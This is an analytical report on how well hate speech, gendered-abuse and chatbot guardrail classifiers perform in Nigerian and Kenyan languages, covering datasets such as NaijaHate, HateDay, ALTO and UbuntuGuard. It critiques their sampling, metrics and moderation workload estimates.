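| Keyword search | 1,607 | 33% | Training |
| Active learning | 2,405 | 25% | Training |
| Top-scored by ten models | 1,965 | 50% | Testing |
| Random | 29,999 | 0.16% | Testing |

Tonneau and colleagues held back a tenth of the training tweets as another test set, and repeated this with ten different splits. As in most published tests, the held-out tweets come from the same searches as the training tweets.

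The team built its own model, NaijaXLM-T, by further pre-training the multilingual model XLM-R on 2.2 billion Nigerian tweets. The team then fine-tuned this and other models on the training samples. The table gives average precision on hate, in percent.

| Model | Labelled training data | Held-out | Top-scored | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaijaXLM-T | NaijaHate | 83.4 | 89.3 | 33.7 |
| BERTweet | NaijaHate | 83.6 | 88.5 | 34.0 |
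| AfroXLMR | NaijaHate | 79.7 | 86.1 | 24.7 |
| AfriBERTa | NaijaHate | 70.1 | 80.1 | 12.5 |
| XLM-T | HERDPhobia | – | 68.9 | 3.3 |
| XLM-T | HateXplain (US posts) | – | 51.8 | 0.6 |
| Perspective API | Not public | – | 60.2 | 4.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | None | – | 60.3 | 3.1 |

The best models had an average precision between 83% and 90% on selected tweets but 34% on random ones. A program that sorted tweets at random would score about 50% on the top-scored sample and about 0.16% on the random one. A model that scores 34% on random tweets therefore ranks hate far better than chance, while GPT-3.5's 60% on the top-scored tweets is only slightly better than chance.

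The relative difference between the models was also much smaller on the selected tweets than on random ones. On the top-scored sample, NaijaXLM-T's score was about one and a half times that of Perspective API, Google's ready-made tool for scoring toxic text. On random tweets, it was about eight times as high. Someone choosing between them based on the selected tweets might have decided that Perspective API was good enough.

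The results for Perspective API and GPT-3.5 are now mainly of historical interest, because the team ran Perspective API in February 2024 and used a 2023 version of GPT-3.5. The team gave GPT-3.5 a prompt that did not define hate, asked it about each tweet five times, and used the share of "hateful" answers as the score. This allows only six different scores, too few to rank 30,000 tweets precisely.

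Training data from another country caused some errors. The classifier trained on American posts gave high hate scores to a Hausa phrase meaning "How are you?" because one of its words is spelled like an antisemitic slur. The classifier trained on HERDPhobia, a Nigerian dataset that covers only hatred of Fulani herdsmen, also had trouble, doing poorly on other kinds of hate, such as misogyny.

Pre-training on Nigerian tweets helped. To check that the benefit didn't come simply from more text, Tonneau and colleagues trained a second NaijaXLM-T on 198 million Nigerian tweets, the same number as the worldwide tweets used to train XLM-T. It scored 33.1% on random tweets, compared with 22.5% for XLM-T. Extra pre-training on Pidgin news didn't help XLM-R, perhaps because news reports don't resemble tweets. XLM-R scored 19.1% with this training, slightly below the 22.1% it scored without it.

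The 34% mostly measures detection in Nigerian English, because about 77% of the random sample is in English. That is also why BERTweet, which was pre-trained only on English tweets, did as well as NaijaXLM-T. If hate were equally common in every language, only about four of the 49 hateful tweets would be in Pidgin and almost none in Hausa or Yoruba, so the sample provides little evidence about detection in African languages.

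A similar test for Yoruba would take a lot of work. At a prevalence of 0.16%, annotators would have to read about 62,500 random Yoruba tweets to find 100 hateful ones. Only about 1% of Nigerian tweets are in Yoruba, so researchers would first have to sort through about six million Nigerian tweets to collect those 62,500.

### How many posts people would have to review

Tonneau and colleagues found no threshold at which NaijaXLM-T had both precision and recall above 50% on random tweets. Its best possible F1 was 0.395. They concluded that automatic removal was undesirable, and estimated how much work it would take for people to check the tweets that the classifier flagged:

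share of all posts to review = recall × prevalence ÷ precision

To catch 60% of hateful tweets, reviewers would have to check about 1% of all tweets. Nigerian users posted about 920,000 tweets a day in 2023, so reviewers would check about 9,200 a day. By the formula, precision at this point is just under 10%, so about one in ten of the tweets they checked would be hateful. Without a classifier, they would have to read 60% of all tweets to catch as many.

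The remaining hateful tweets are much harder to find. Catching 76% of all hateful tweets would mean reviewing 10% of all tweets, or 92,000 a day instead of 9,200. At a prevalence of 0.16%, about 1,470 tweets a day are hateful, so the additional 82,800 reviews would catch only about 235 more of them, or one for every 350 tweets checked.

The number of moderators needed depends on how quickly they work and how many check each tweet. In their 2026 moderation study, Tonneau and colleagues assume that a moderator checks 100 tweets an hour and that three moderators check each tweet, which probably overstates the effort. On those assumptions, 9,200 tweets would take about 35 people working eight hours, or 12 if only one person checked each tweet. Reviewing 10% of tweets would take about 345 people, or 115 with one person per tweet.

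These estimates are rough because the sample contains only 49 hateful tweets, and the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%. Overall recall could also look acceptable even if detection failed completely in one language. Hausa makes up about 1% of the sample, so if hate were as common in Hausa as elsewhere, missing every hateful Hausa tweet would lower overall recall by only about one percentage point. An operator that wants to protect Hausa speakers needs a separate recall figure for Hausa, and probably a separate review queue.

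Reviewers could also reduce harm more with the same effort by starting with posts that many people see. In simulations for eight other languages, Tonneau and colleagues ranked tweets by their hate score and the likes, replies and shares they received in the first ten minutes. This could work in Nigeria, but ranking by popularity would give low priority to a threat that only its target is likely to read.

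### Random tweets from Nigeria and Kenya

NaijaHate covers only Nigeria, and its team collected many of the tweets long after users had posted them. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used an archive of every public tweet from the 24 hours beginning on 21 September 2022. The archive's creators captured each tweet about ten minutes after it appeared, before moderators could have removed much. *HateDay* sampled 20,000 random tweets for each of eight languages and four countries, including Nigeria and Kenya. Three Nigerians and three Kenyans labelled the tweets from their own countries.

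English is the main language on Twitter in both countries, but the team selected these tweets by the location in users' profiles, so the samples can include Pidgin, Swahili and mixed text. There are no separate results for these languages.

In HateDay, about 0.3% of the Nigerian tweets and 0.2% of the Kenyan tweets were hateful. For their 2026 study, Tonneau and colleagues labelled 30,000 tweets per country from the same day and found 51 hateful ones from Nigeria (0.17%) and 59 from Kenya (0.20%). The Nigerian figure is probably lower partly because HateDay counts attacks on political groups as hate, while the 2026 study follows Twitter's policy at the time, which did not protect them. An operator therefore has to measure prevalence under its own definition before it can predict precision.

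The HateDay team compared average precision on the random tweets with average precision on existing datasets from each country:

| Model | Nigeria, existing datasets | Nigeria, random | Kenya, existing datasets | Kenya, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaijaXLM-T | 65.7 | 30.9 | – | – |
| Perspective API | 44.1 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 9.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.0 | 2.6 | 24.3 | 1.5 |
| Aya 23 8B | 30.7 | 1.6 | 23.9 | 0.8 |

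NaijaXLM-T scores 30.9% on HateDay's random Nigerian tweets and 33.7% on NaijaHate's random sample. The two samples were collected separately, so their similar results are the best evidence that the model's real performance on Nigerian Twitter is about one third of a perfect score. HateDay's labelling rules draw partly on NaijaHate's, which probably raised the model's HateDay score. Its 65.7% on existing datasets is less reliable because those datasets include NaijaHate, which its developers used to train it.

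In August 2024, the team found no specialised hate speech model for Kenya on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. The best score, Perspective API's 9.1%, has a margin of error of 6.1 points because the Kenyan sample contains only 31 hateful tweets. Llama and Aya are small models from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to how current chat models would perform.

One common cause of low precision was that models gave high hate scores to tweets that were abusive but not hateful. In the Kenyan sample, abusive tweets outnumbered hateful ones among the tweets with the highest scores. In the 12 samples as a whole, models also gave high scores to tweets that quoted hate in order to discuss it.

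More labelled data may not solve this. Tonneau and colleagues compared the groups that existing datasets focus on with the groups that people attacked in each random sample. Detection worked better when the two matched more closely (a correlation of 0.76), while the amount of labelled data had no significant relationship with performance. With only 12 languages and countries, this isn't conclusive, but it suggests that a large Swahili dataset about a past election could still be poor training data for detecting other kinds of hate.

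Based on the Kenyan sample, reviewing 10% of all tweets in that smaller market would mean checking 19,300 a day. In most of the 12 samples, reviewing that share would catch between 70% and 90% of the hate.

### Moving a Twitter classifier to Instagram

Moving a detector to another platform in the same country can also expose it to unfamiliar text. Udeze and Voigt collected 35,000 public comments from Instablog9ja, a popular Nigerian Instagram account, between July and September 2024. They ran the NaijaXLM-T classifier on the comments, picked 500 from each class it predicted, and labelled these by hand. The final test set has 1,396 comments.

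The classifier had high recall (94.1%) but low precision (38.0%) on hate. It recognised only 63.2% of neutral comments as neutral and labelled 63.3% of all comments correctly. Udeze and Voigt conclude that classifiers trained on Twitter overpredict hate on Instagram because people express hostility differently there.

That may be true, but the test can't separate the effect of the platform from the classifier's usual weakness. On random Nigerian tweets, the same model also flags many harmless posts unless the operator accepts low recall. A fair comparison would need tweets selected in the same way, by predicted class, and labelled by the same people.

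The way the comments were selected also makes recall look better than it is. As an invented example, suppose the classifier labelled 1,000 of the 35,000 comments hateful, 4,000 abusive and 30,000 neutral, and annotators then checked 500 from each class.

| Predicted class | All comments | Checked | Truly hateful among those checked | Estimated hateful in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 1,000 | 500 | 190 | 380 |
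| Abusive | 4,000 | 500 | 8 | 64 |
| Neutral | 30,000 | 500 | 4 | 240 |

Among the checked comments, the classifier caught 190 of 202 hateful ones, a recall of 94%. But each checked comment that it labelled neutral represents 60 others, while each one it labelled hateful represents two. Over all 35,000 comments, the classifier caught about 380 of 684 hateful ones, a recall of 56%. Precision is 38% in both cases, as long as the 500 comments were randomly selected from those the classifier labelled hateful.

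The classifier had a higher F1 on comments only in Pidgin (0.67) than on those only in English (0.57), which suggests that Pidgin is not the main obstacle to detecting hate in Nigeria, at least for this model. About 7% of the tweets in its pre-training (roughly 150 million) were in Pidgin, and a detector without that pre-training might still do badly on Pidgin.

The gap could also simply reflect differences in how common hate is, because F1 rises when hate is more common. If the classifier had 94% recall and a 24% false-alarm rate in every language, its F1 would be 0.57 where 15% of comments were hateful and 0.67 where 22% were. The study's regression analysis doesn't support this explanation, since it links hateful Instagram comments with slightly less Pidgin than neutral ones, though the link is not statistically significant. Reporting recall and false-alarm rates separately for each language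 would show whether the classifier itself performs differently across languages.

The scores also suggest that the classifier had more trouble with languages other than Pidgin and English. Its F1 for the whole sample was about 0.54, lower than its F1 for Pidgin, for English or for mixtures of the two. An overall F1 can't be lower than that of every group, so the classifier must have scored below 0.54 on the remaining comments, which presumably include Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and other mixtures.

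Only two people, Udeze and a graduate student in linguistics, labelled the data. They agreed closely on tweets, with a kappa of 0.88, but there is no agreement figure for the Instagram comments. The classifier had suggested an initial label for each comment, which could have influenced the annotators. All the comments come from one account over three months, so the results may not apply to private accounts or to other parts of Instagram.

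An operator testing a detector on a new platform can avoid most of these problems by sampling from every predicted class, hiding the predictions from annotators and weighting the results as in the example. Missed hate is the hardest to measure. If NaijaXLM-T flagged 1% of Nigerian tweets and caught 60% of the hate, only about one in 1,550 of the remaining tweets would be hateful, and a random check of 10,000 of them would find about six. The operator can check more efficiently by sampling a larger share of the posts that scored just below the threshold, where missed hate is more common, and adjusting the weights accordingly.

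## Testing the detection of gendered harassment

A detector can do well on a general hate speech dataset and still miss most abuse of women, because these datasets contain very little of it. The table shows how often Muhammad and colleagues recorded gender as a target of hate in AfriHate. The last column is an estimate that assumes gendered tweets went into the test set at the same rate as other hateful tweets.

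| Language | Hateful tweets | Gender as a target | Gendered tweets in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 343 | 2 | 0 or 1 |
| Yoruba | 150 | 13 | About 9 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 1,177 | 50 | About 8 |
| Swahili | 3,974 | 117 | About 18 |

If a Swahili detector missed every gendered tweet, its recall on hate would fall by only about three percentage points. All four languages have too few gendered tweets for a reliable separate score. According to *ALTO*, a 2026 dataset of gendered abuse, the public version of AfriHate also lacked the Swahili target labels, so other researchers could not pick out the 117 gendered tweets.

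AfriHate's abusive class doesn't identify gendered harassment, because annotators recorded targets only for hateful tweets. If someone called a female candidate a prostitute and the annotators treated this as a personal insult, nothing in the data would connect the tweet with gender.

There is some evidence that gendered hate is harder for models to detect than other hate. For HateDay, Tonneau and colleagues examined the hateful tweets that the best model in each sample failed to rank in its top 1%. In 7 of the 12 samples, just over half, gender was a more common target among these missed tweets than among hateful tweets in general. HateDay reports no separate result for Nigeria or Kenya.

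### Collecting and labelling Swahili abuse

The most detailed test in any of the four languages uses *ALTO*, a dataset from researchers at the technology non-profit Meedan and the Oxford Internet Institute. Of its 3,022 texts, 1,042 are in Swahili and the rest are in Levantine Arabic and African French.

Civil-society groups, including the Kenyan network KICTANet, ran tiplines on WhatsApp, Telegram and Facebook Messenger where people could forward abuse they had seen. Far more tips came from some regions than others, so the team also searched X for keywords the groups had chosen. The two sources together gave 4,798 Swahili texts. The team left out anything from Instagram, TikTok and other image or video platforms.

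To decide which texts to label, the team used active learning. After two small batches, a model trained on the labels so far picked the texts it was least sure about, measured by normalized entropy:

entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ ÷ log K

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gives to class i, and K is the number of classes. With two classes, a 50–50 prediction has an entropy of 1, while a 90–10 prediction has an entropy of about 0.47. The team also picked texts that seemed unlike those the model had already learned from. Choosing texts this way saves labelling effort, but it probably gives the dataset more borderline cases than ordinary abuse contains.

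The team considered random sampling impractical, and wrote that HateDay's 45,000 Kenyan items included only 17 cases of gender-based violence. The 45,000 figure is wrong or comes from somewhere else, because Tonneau and colleagues sampled 20,000 Kenyan tweets for HateDay, of which 31 were hateful. The case for targeted collection is still strong with the smaller total, because if the 17 cases are correct, they make up about one tweet in 1,200, and finding 100 would mean reading nearly 120,000 random tweets.

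Annotators first decided whether each text was gendered, meaning directed at or about women, girls or people with other vulnerable gender or sexual identities. They then chose a main category and a subtype. The table counts only the Swahili labels that the annotators agreed on or an expert settled. The subtypes don't add up to the category totals because some texts have a settled category but no settled subtype.

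| Category | Subtype | What it covers | Swahili texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment and hate speech (268) | Derogation | Explicit insults, accusations and attacks | 133 |
| | Animosity | Stereotypes, condescension, backhanded compliments | 27 |
| | Objectification and dehumanization | Treating someone as a sexual object or as less than human | 20 |
| | Sexual harassment | Unwanted sexual remarks that degrade or intimidate | 6 |
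| Threats and incitement (12) | Physical violence | Threatening or encouraging physical harm | 3 |
| | Sexual violence | Threatening or encouraging sexual assault | 4 |
| | Damning | Asking God to harm someone | 0 |
| Doxxing (87) | Disclosure | Publishing private information, such as an address | 21 |
| | Threat or incitement | Threatening to publish it or asking others to | 64 |

Another 385 texts had a settled label of no gender-based violence. Agreement was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.47 on the main category and 0.62 on the subtype.

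The team found doxxing only in Swahili, but the tiplines and keywords differed between regions, so this doesn't show that doxxing is more common in Kenya than in Jordan or Benin. Most of the Swahili cases were threats or requests to expose someone, which a text detector has some chance of recognising. A phone number on its own is much harder to recognise as doxxing, because the same number could appear in an advertisement. The team removed the doxxing texts from the public dataset to protect survivors, so other researchers can't use them to test a detector.

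Early meetings with the annotators showed that the guidelines were unclear about how to label texts that insult a man with a slur for women. The annotators and researchers agreed that such a text is gendered but usually isn't gender-based violence, because it doesn't target a woman or a gender minority. They made an exception for extreme cases that would probably distress women who read them, and relabelled the earlier texts to match.

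The rule makes sense for measuring attacks on women, but under it a detector raises a false alarm whenever it flags a female slur aimed at a man. A platform that wants to keep all such slurs out of its comments would need a different rule. The team's rule is also difficult to apply. In one of the team's examples, the writer swears at supporters of Kenya's President Ruto with an obscene phrase about the listener's mother, and the team labelled it "not gendered". In another, the writer complains that a female leader has spoiled women's reputation for leadership and should have served the people like a mother. The team labelled it gendered but harmless, though another annotator might have called it a stereotype.

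### What the detectors missed in Swahili

For the tests, the team kept only texts on which annotators fully agreed, had a minor disagreement, or had an expert decide the label. This left 635 Swahili texts, about 241 of them abusive, and removed many of the hardest cases.

The team tried three kinds of ready-made detector. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is an open model, available with 20 or 120 billion parameters, that classifies text according to a policy in its prompt. The team gave it the category definitions and eight examples. "Learning from the Worst" is a 2021 hate speech classifier that works only in English, so the team ran it on Google translations. Perspective API had an F1 of 0.72 in Arabic and 0.64 in French, but it doesn't support Swahili.

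The team also fine-tuned one AfroXLMR model on Swahili and a larger one on all three languages. They trained each model on four fifths of the data, tested it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every text had been used for testing.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Learning from the Worst, translated text | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
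| AfroXLMR, fine-tuned on Swahili | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| AfroXLMR-76L, fine-tuned on three languages | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.67 |

All the ready-made detectors missed more than half of the abuse. Because 38% of the texts are abusive, flagging every text would have given an F1 of 0.55, higher than any of theirs. Flagging everything would be useless in practice, so an F1 of 0.50 on this test is little evidence that a detector is useful.

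Fine-tuning doubled the number of abusive texts caught, from about 94 with the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model to about 188 with the Swahili model, but false alarms rose from about 30 to about 125. Part of the increase comes from the training method, which gave extra weight to abusive examples and so made the models more likely to flag texts. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but the team reports Swahili precision and recall at only one threshold.

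The next table shows the percentage of texts that each model missed for each of the four kinds of abuse, and the percentage of harmless texts that it wrongly flagged as abuse.

| Type of text | Texts | Safeguard 120B | Safeguard 20B | Learning from the Worst | AfroXLMR, Swahili | AfroXLMR-76L, three languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derogation | 120 | 56 | 55 | 44 | 20 | 15 |
| Animosity | 21 | 62 | 52 | 33 | 14 | 0 |
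| Objectification | 20 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 45 | 40 |
| Doxxing | 13 | 62 | 77 | 77 | 46 | 31 |
| Harmless, gendered | 89 | 19 | 40 | 33 | 66 | 75 |
| Harmless, not gendered | 305 | 4 | 11 | 21 | 22 | 26 |

The team concludes that detectors often miss covert harms such as animosity. But in Swahili, fine-tuning nearly eliminated errors on animosity, and detectors remained weak on objectification and doxxing. These figures rest on very few texts. Only 13 of the 87 doxxing cases are in this comparison, so one text changes the doxxing result by almost eight percentage points. The team reports no error rate for threats because there were too few of them.

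The results on translated text are mixed. The team argues that translation from Swahili loses the signs of harm, and annotators who checked 20 translations per language found that recent slang and covert abuse often disappeared. Yet the English classifier caught more derogation in the translations than gpt-oss-safeguard caught in the original Swahili. The classifier's failure to detect doxxing may have little to do with translation, since training on hate speech would not necessarily teach it to flag an address.

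A more serious problem for anyone using the fine-tuned models is that they flagged 66% to 75% of harmless texts about women or gender. The likely reason is that about 73% of the gendered Swahili texts were abusive, so a model could do fairly well by treating any mention of women as a sign of abuse. Such a model might hide a post congratulating a female politician, or one in which a woman describes the abuse she has received. Adding many more harmless posts about women to the training data would be a sensible next step.

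On ordinary traffic, false alarms would also far outnumber correct flags. The team tested the models on another 140 Swahili texts from HateDay, of which only three were abusive. The ready-made detectors missed all three and the fine-tuned models caught two, but three texts are too few to compare them. The fine-tuned models wrongly flagged about 11% of the harmless texts. If 17 in every 20,000 tweets are gendered abuse, 100,000 tweets would contain 85 cases. The Swahili model would catch about 66 of them and wrongly flag about 10,900 other tweets, so only about one flag in 165 would be right. The model would be more useful where abuse is more common, for example in replies to women candidates or reports to a tipline.

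### Sexism in Hausa

The Hausa test covers sexism, which overlaps only partly with harassment. Muhammad, Hassan and Inuwa-Dutse asked 33 Hausa speakers in a pilot and another 33 in the main study what sexism meant to them. The participants most often used the phrase *wariyar jinsi*, or gender discrimination. Two native speakers sorted the main study's answers into themes:

- Discrimination because of someone's gender (43%)
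- Unequal treatment of men and women (26%)
- Limiting jobs or qualities to one gender (20%)
- Prejudice or mistreatment of women (11%)

The sorting was consistent, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82. But nearly nine in ten participants were men, and most of the answers describe unfairness in society rather than attacks on a particular woman. The published examples, such as "Women are not to be trusted," don't target a particular woman either. A detector could recognise all of them and still miss a threat or a demand for sexual photos.

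| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, five examples | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| XLM-R, fine-tuned | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek, five examples | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Grok, five examples | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Multilingual BERT, fine-tuned | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Support vector machine (an older, simpler method) | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

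BERT normally learns from English text, yet here it beat its multilingual version, which adds to the suspicion that models partly separate the two classes by style. The researchers don't give the size of the test set, so it is unclear which gaps between models are large enough to matter. The score for GPT-5 with ten examples also contains an error. Its precision of 0.67 and recall of 0.73 allow an F1 of at most about 0.70, but the published F1 is 0.73.

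The researchers report that models had trouble with idioms, sarcasm and requests for clarification. In one example, the statement "A woman is best suited to the home" is sexist, but a question asking whether it is true is not. GPT-5 labelled both sexist. People had read another sentence, about whether a woman knows how hard it is to earn a living, as a sarcastic insult, but GPT-5 labelled it not sexist. Both sentences that GPT-5 mislabelled end in *ne*, a small word that may have made the tone harder to judge.

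GPT-5 correctly labelled the idiom *Mata adon gari* ("women are the ornament of the town") as sexist. Its label also matched the human one for *Mace mai kamar maza* ("a woman like men"), which the researchers describe as mocking but which could be praise in another context. These sentences are too few to show how often models misread idioms. A proper test would need many idioms, each in both hostile and friendly contexts.

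### Women as targets in Nigerian Pidgin

Pidgin abuse of women is common enough to need its own test. Udeze and Voigt found that, of the groups they tracked, women were the most frequent targets of insults on both Twitter and Instagram. On Instagram, writers used Pidgin disproportionately often when attacking women, Hausa people and LGBTQ+ people. *Ashawo*, meaning prostitute, was among the 20 most frequent words in the hateful comments.

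Women were the most frequent targets of demonization on Instagram and the only group commenters incited violence against. On Twitter, they were among the main targets of dehumanizing language.

The Instagram results come from comments on a single account, and a classifier's predictions determined which comments people labelled. If the classifier tended to miss veiled attacks on women, the sample would contain too few of them. The Twitter results come from 6,000 tweets in the NaijaHate dataset, whose creators found most of the hateful tweets by keyword or with a model. The rankings are therefore better evidence of which kinds of abuse exist than of how common each kind is in Nigeria.

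Udeze and Voigt measured how well the classifier detected hate in Pidgin, but not how well it detected hate against women. The classifier's F1 of 0.67 on Pidgin could combine good results on ethnic slurs with poor results on misogyny. Udeze and Voigt published the labelled comments, including the target groups, so another researcher could calculate recall for hate against women. The data may include too few hateful Pidgin comments about women for a precise figure, but even a rough estimate would be new.

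### Counting abuse of women candidates

Researchers sometimes measure abuse with a classifier they have not tested. *The Cost of Candidacy* (Kisejjere and Nyamwire, 2026), a study for the research organisation Pollicy, followed the accounts of women politicians and human rights defenders in Tanzania and Côte d'Ivoire throughout 2025, when both countries held elections. The study collected more than 100,000 posts and comments from Instagram, Facebook and X.

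The researchers translated the Swahili and French texts into English, then gave them to Gemma 3, an open Google model, with definitions of six kinds of abuse and a neutral class but no labelled examples. The kinds of abuse included personal attacks, gendered slurs, sextortion, cyberstalking and doxxing. In both countries, personal attacks and insults were the most common abuse in every period, although most replies were harmless or supportive.

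Kisejjere and Nyamwire do not report checking the model's labels against labels from Swahili or French speakers. They acknowledge that the model may have misclassified culturally specific abuse and that translation could have weakened local insults. The *ALTO* results suggest that these errors could be common, since every ready-made detector in that test missed more than half of the Swahili abuse. The test did not include Gemma 3, so its error rate is unknown. The results for Côte d'Ivoire also include "body shaming" and "hate speech", neither of which is on the list of categories that the researchers say they gave the model.

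The finding that abuse rises during elections is plausible but less well supported than it appears. The researchers collected about 73,000 Tanzanian posts from July to the start of October, nearly three times as many as in the first half of the year, and this period had the most personal attacks. More posts would produce more attacks even if the share of abusive posts stayed the same, and the study doesn't compare the shares. It also counts October as "post-election", although Tanzania voted on 29 October. The number of posts then fell to 1,323, mainly because the government shut down the internet and restricted social media, so the last period can't show how abuse changes after a normal election.

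Group discussions with 16 women in Tanzania and 20 in Côte d'Ivoire give better evidence of what detectors need to find. Fourteen of the Tanzanian women had experienced or witnessed online harassment. One said that someone had put her head on a sexual image and sent it to her mother. A text classifier that checks public comments would not cover that message. Another participant said people wrote that a candidate without children should find a way to have a child instead of entering politics. That comment contains no slur and might look like advice in machine translation.

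Swahili speakers could check the model with fairly little effort by labelling a few hundred posts from each period, including many that the model classified as neutral. If its error rates were similar in every period, the trend might be sound even if the totals were wrong. But the error rates may differ, because campaigns produce new slogans and insults. For example, women in the Tanzanian discussions said that harassment followed the ruling party's hashtag #OktobaTunatiki wherever it appeared.

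### Whether women should do the labelling

All the annotators for *ALTO* were women, whereas most of the people who supplied Hausa examples of sexism were men. The argument for choosing women is that they are more likely to recognise abuse that others overlook. The *ALTO* paper cites research showing that people from a targeted group often disagree with the majority and that majority voting can hide their views.

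The objection to using only women as annotators is that one group's view is still partial. The team acknowledges that gender-based violence also affects LGBTQ+ people, whose perspective an all-women group may miss. Its four Swahili annotators were also all Kenyan university graduates aged 25 to 35, and all were members of the partner organisations or consultants to them. An older woman in rural Tanzania might disagree with them about what is a joke and what is an insult. Women also disagree with each other, as the alpha of 0.47 on the main category shows.

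The annotators' gender may also have mattered less than it seems. They followed definitions that the researchers wrote and the annotators helped revise, and an expert settled disagreements. No men labelled the same texts, so nobody can tell how much choosing women changed the labels. Labelling also exposes women to more of the abuse they already face. The team trained its annotators on trauma before they started, which may reduce the harm but can't remove it.

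Women's labels are the better standard for testing whether a detector protects women, because women are the ones harmed when it misses a threat. The annotators should include women of different ages, countries and backgrounds, and LGBTQ+ people for abuse aimed at them. Asking some men to label a sample of the same texts would show where the groups disagree. An evaluator could then report the detector's score against each group's labels, which is more informative than scoring it against a single combined vote.

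### Where no test exists

No published test appears to measure how well any detector finds harassment of women in Yoruba or Nigerian Pidgin. The 13 Yoruba and 50 Pidgin tweets in AfriHate are too few for such a test. Anyone who claims that a product protects women in these languages therefore needs to provide new evidence.

Hausa has a test for sexist statements but apparently none for threats, sexual harassment or doxxing. The Swahili test gives useful results only for explicit insults. Its annotators were all from Kenya, so performance on Tanzanian Swahili is unknown. None of these datasets covers manipulated images or voice notes.

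A first test in Pidgin could start with the Instagram comments that Udeze and Voigt labelled, and perhaps with the Nigerian YouTube comments in GENDIS if enough of them are in Pidgin. A Yoruba test would need new data, ideally collected with women's organisations that already receive reports of abuse. Either test would need about 100 examples of each kind of harm.

A test set would also need harmless posts that resemble the abusive ones. For *ashawo*, these could include a woman repeating what someone called her, friends using the word as a joke and a news report about sex workers. Without such posts, a detector that flags every mention of the word would get a perfect score.

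## Testing the safety filters of chatbots

A chatbot's filter has to catch requests for harmful help as well as hostile words. A good score on labelled tweets is therefore weak evidence that the filter works, and an evaluator needs to test it on requests and replies.

### What a guardrail model receives and returns

Besides labelling a message or conversation safe or unsafe, many guardrail models return a category of harm, such as violence or fraud.

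Meta's Llama Guard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard each use a fixed list of categories that their developers chose before training. A Nigerian bank or school cannot easily add its own rules. Models such as gpt-oss-safeguard instead follow a policy that the operator supplies with each conversation.

In *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) built two models with different outputs. The smaller one returns only "safe" or "unsafe". The larger one returns four lines: a general safety label, whether the text breaks the operator's rules, which rules it breaks, and a short explanation in English. The longer output helps an operator find a badly written rule, but it requires more computation.

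A safety filter that applies a written policy has to interpret both the policy and the conversation. In Nigeria or Kenya, either could be in English or a local language, and the language of each affects how well the filter works.

### Three language settings in UbuntuGuard

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight guardrail models and seven general language models on conversations in 10 African languages, including Hausa, Yoruba and Swahili. The study started with English questions from Google's Amplify Initiative, written by 155 doctors, teachers, lawyers, religious leaders and other specialists in six African countries to provoke bad answers.

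For each question, GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules on how a chatbot should respond in that country. Two other models then wrote short conversations. In one version the chatbot follows every rule, and in the other it breaks at least one. Google Translate put the rules and conversations into the African languages.

In one example, a user has heard that Nigerian pastors are rich and asks whether to become one. The policy forbids presenting the job as a way to get rich quickly, but the chatbot suggests that starting a ministry could be lucrative. The guardrail model should label this conversation a violation.

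The table gives F1 for 11 of the 15 models.

| Model | All English | Policy in English, conversation localized | All localized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| CultureGuard 8B | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| DynaGuard 8B | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
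| Llama 3.1 8B (general) | 96.2 | 77.3 | 69.7 |
| gpt-oss 20B (general) | 98.5 | 81.4 | 75.4 |
| gpt-oss 120B (general) | 94.2 | 80.3 | 64.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (general) | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 (general) | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model's score fell 14 points when the conversation was in an African language and another 30 when the policy was too. Of the 15 models, 11 did better with an English policy than with a translated one. Operators can usually choose the policy's language, so English is worth trying first, even for a chatbot that speaks only Hausa. Some of the advantage may disappear if people translate the policy, because Google Translate translated it less well than the conversations.

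Errors also varied by language. The models that Abdullahi and colleagues compared by language misclassified 19% of Swahili conversations when given an English policy and 24% when given a Swahili one. With localized policies, the error rate for Nyanja, a language of Malawi, was 44%.

### Why a small gap can be a bad sign

PolyGuard scores slightly higher in the African languages than in English, rising from 58.3 to 60.9, while DeepSeek-3.1 loses 18 points. DeepSeek still leads PolyGuard by 20 points when everything is localized, so someone who ranked the models by the size of the gap would choose PolyGuard despite its lower score.

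PolyGuard may do worse than a program that simply flags every conversation. Each question produced one compliant conversation and one violation. If the test set kept that balance, such a program would have a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 66.7, and PolyGuard's F1 is lower than that in all three settings. Its small gap means only that it performs about equally badly in every language.

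This doesn't prove that PolyGuard would miss a threat. Its developers trained it on fixed categories of harm, and poor career advice about the ministry probably fits none of them. Abdullahi and colleagues measure whether a model can enforce detailed local rules, so a filter could fail their test and still catch a request for help with blackmail.

CultureGuard's F1 fell from 86.8 in English to 67.0 with everything localized. The drop must come from false alarms, because Abdullahi and colleagues report that CultureGuard missed more violations in English than in the African languages. The two F1 scores imply that its precision in the localized setting was about 60% at most, and its F1 there is almost exactly what it would get by flagging everything.

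An evaluator should therefore report the gap along with the score in each language, the recall, the false-alarm rate, and the score of a program that flags everything.

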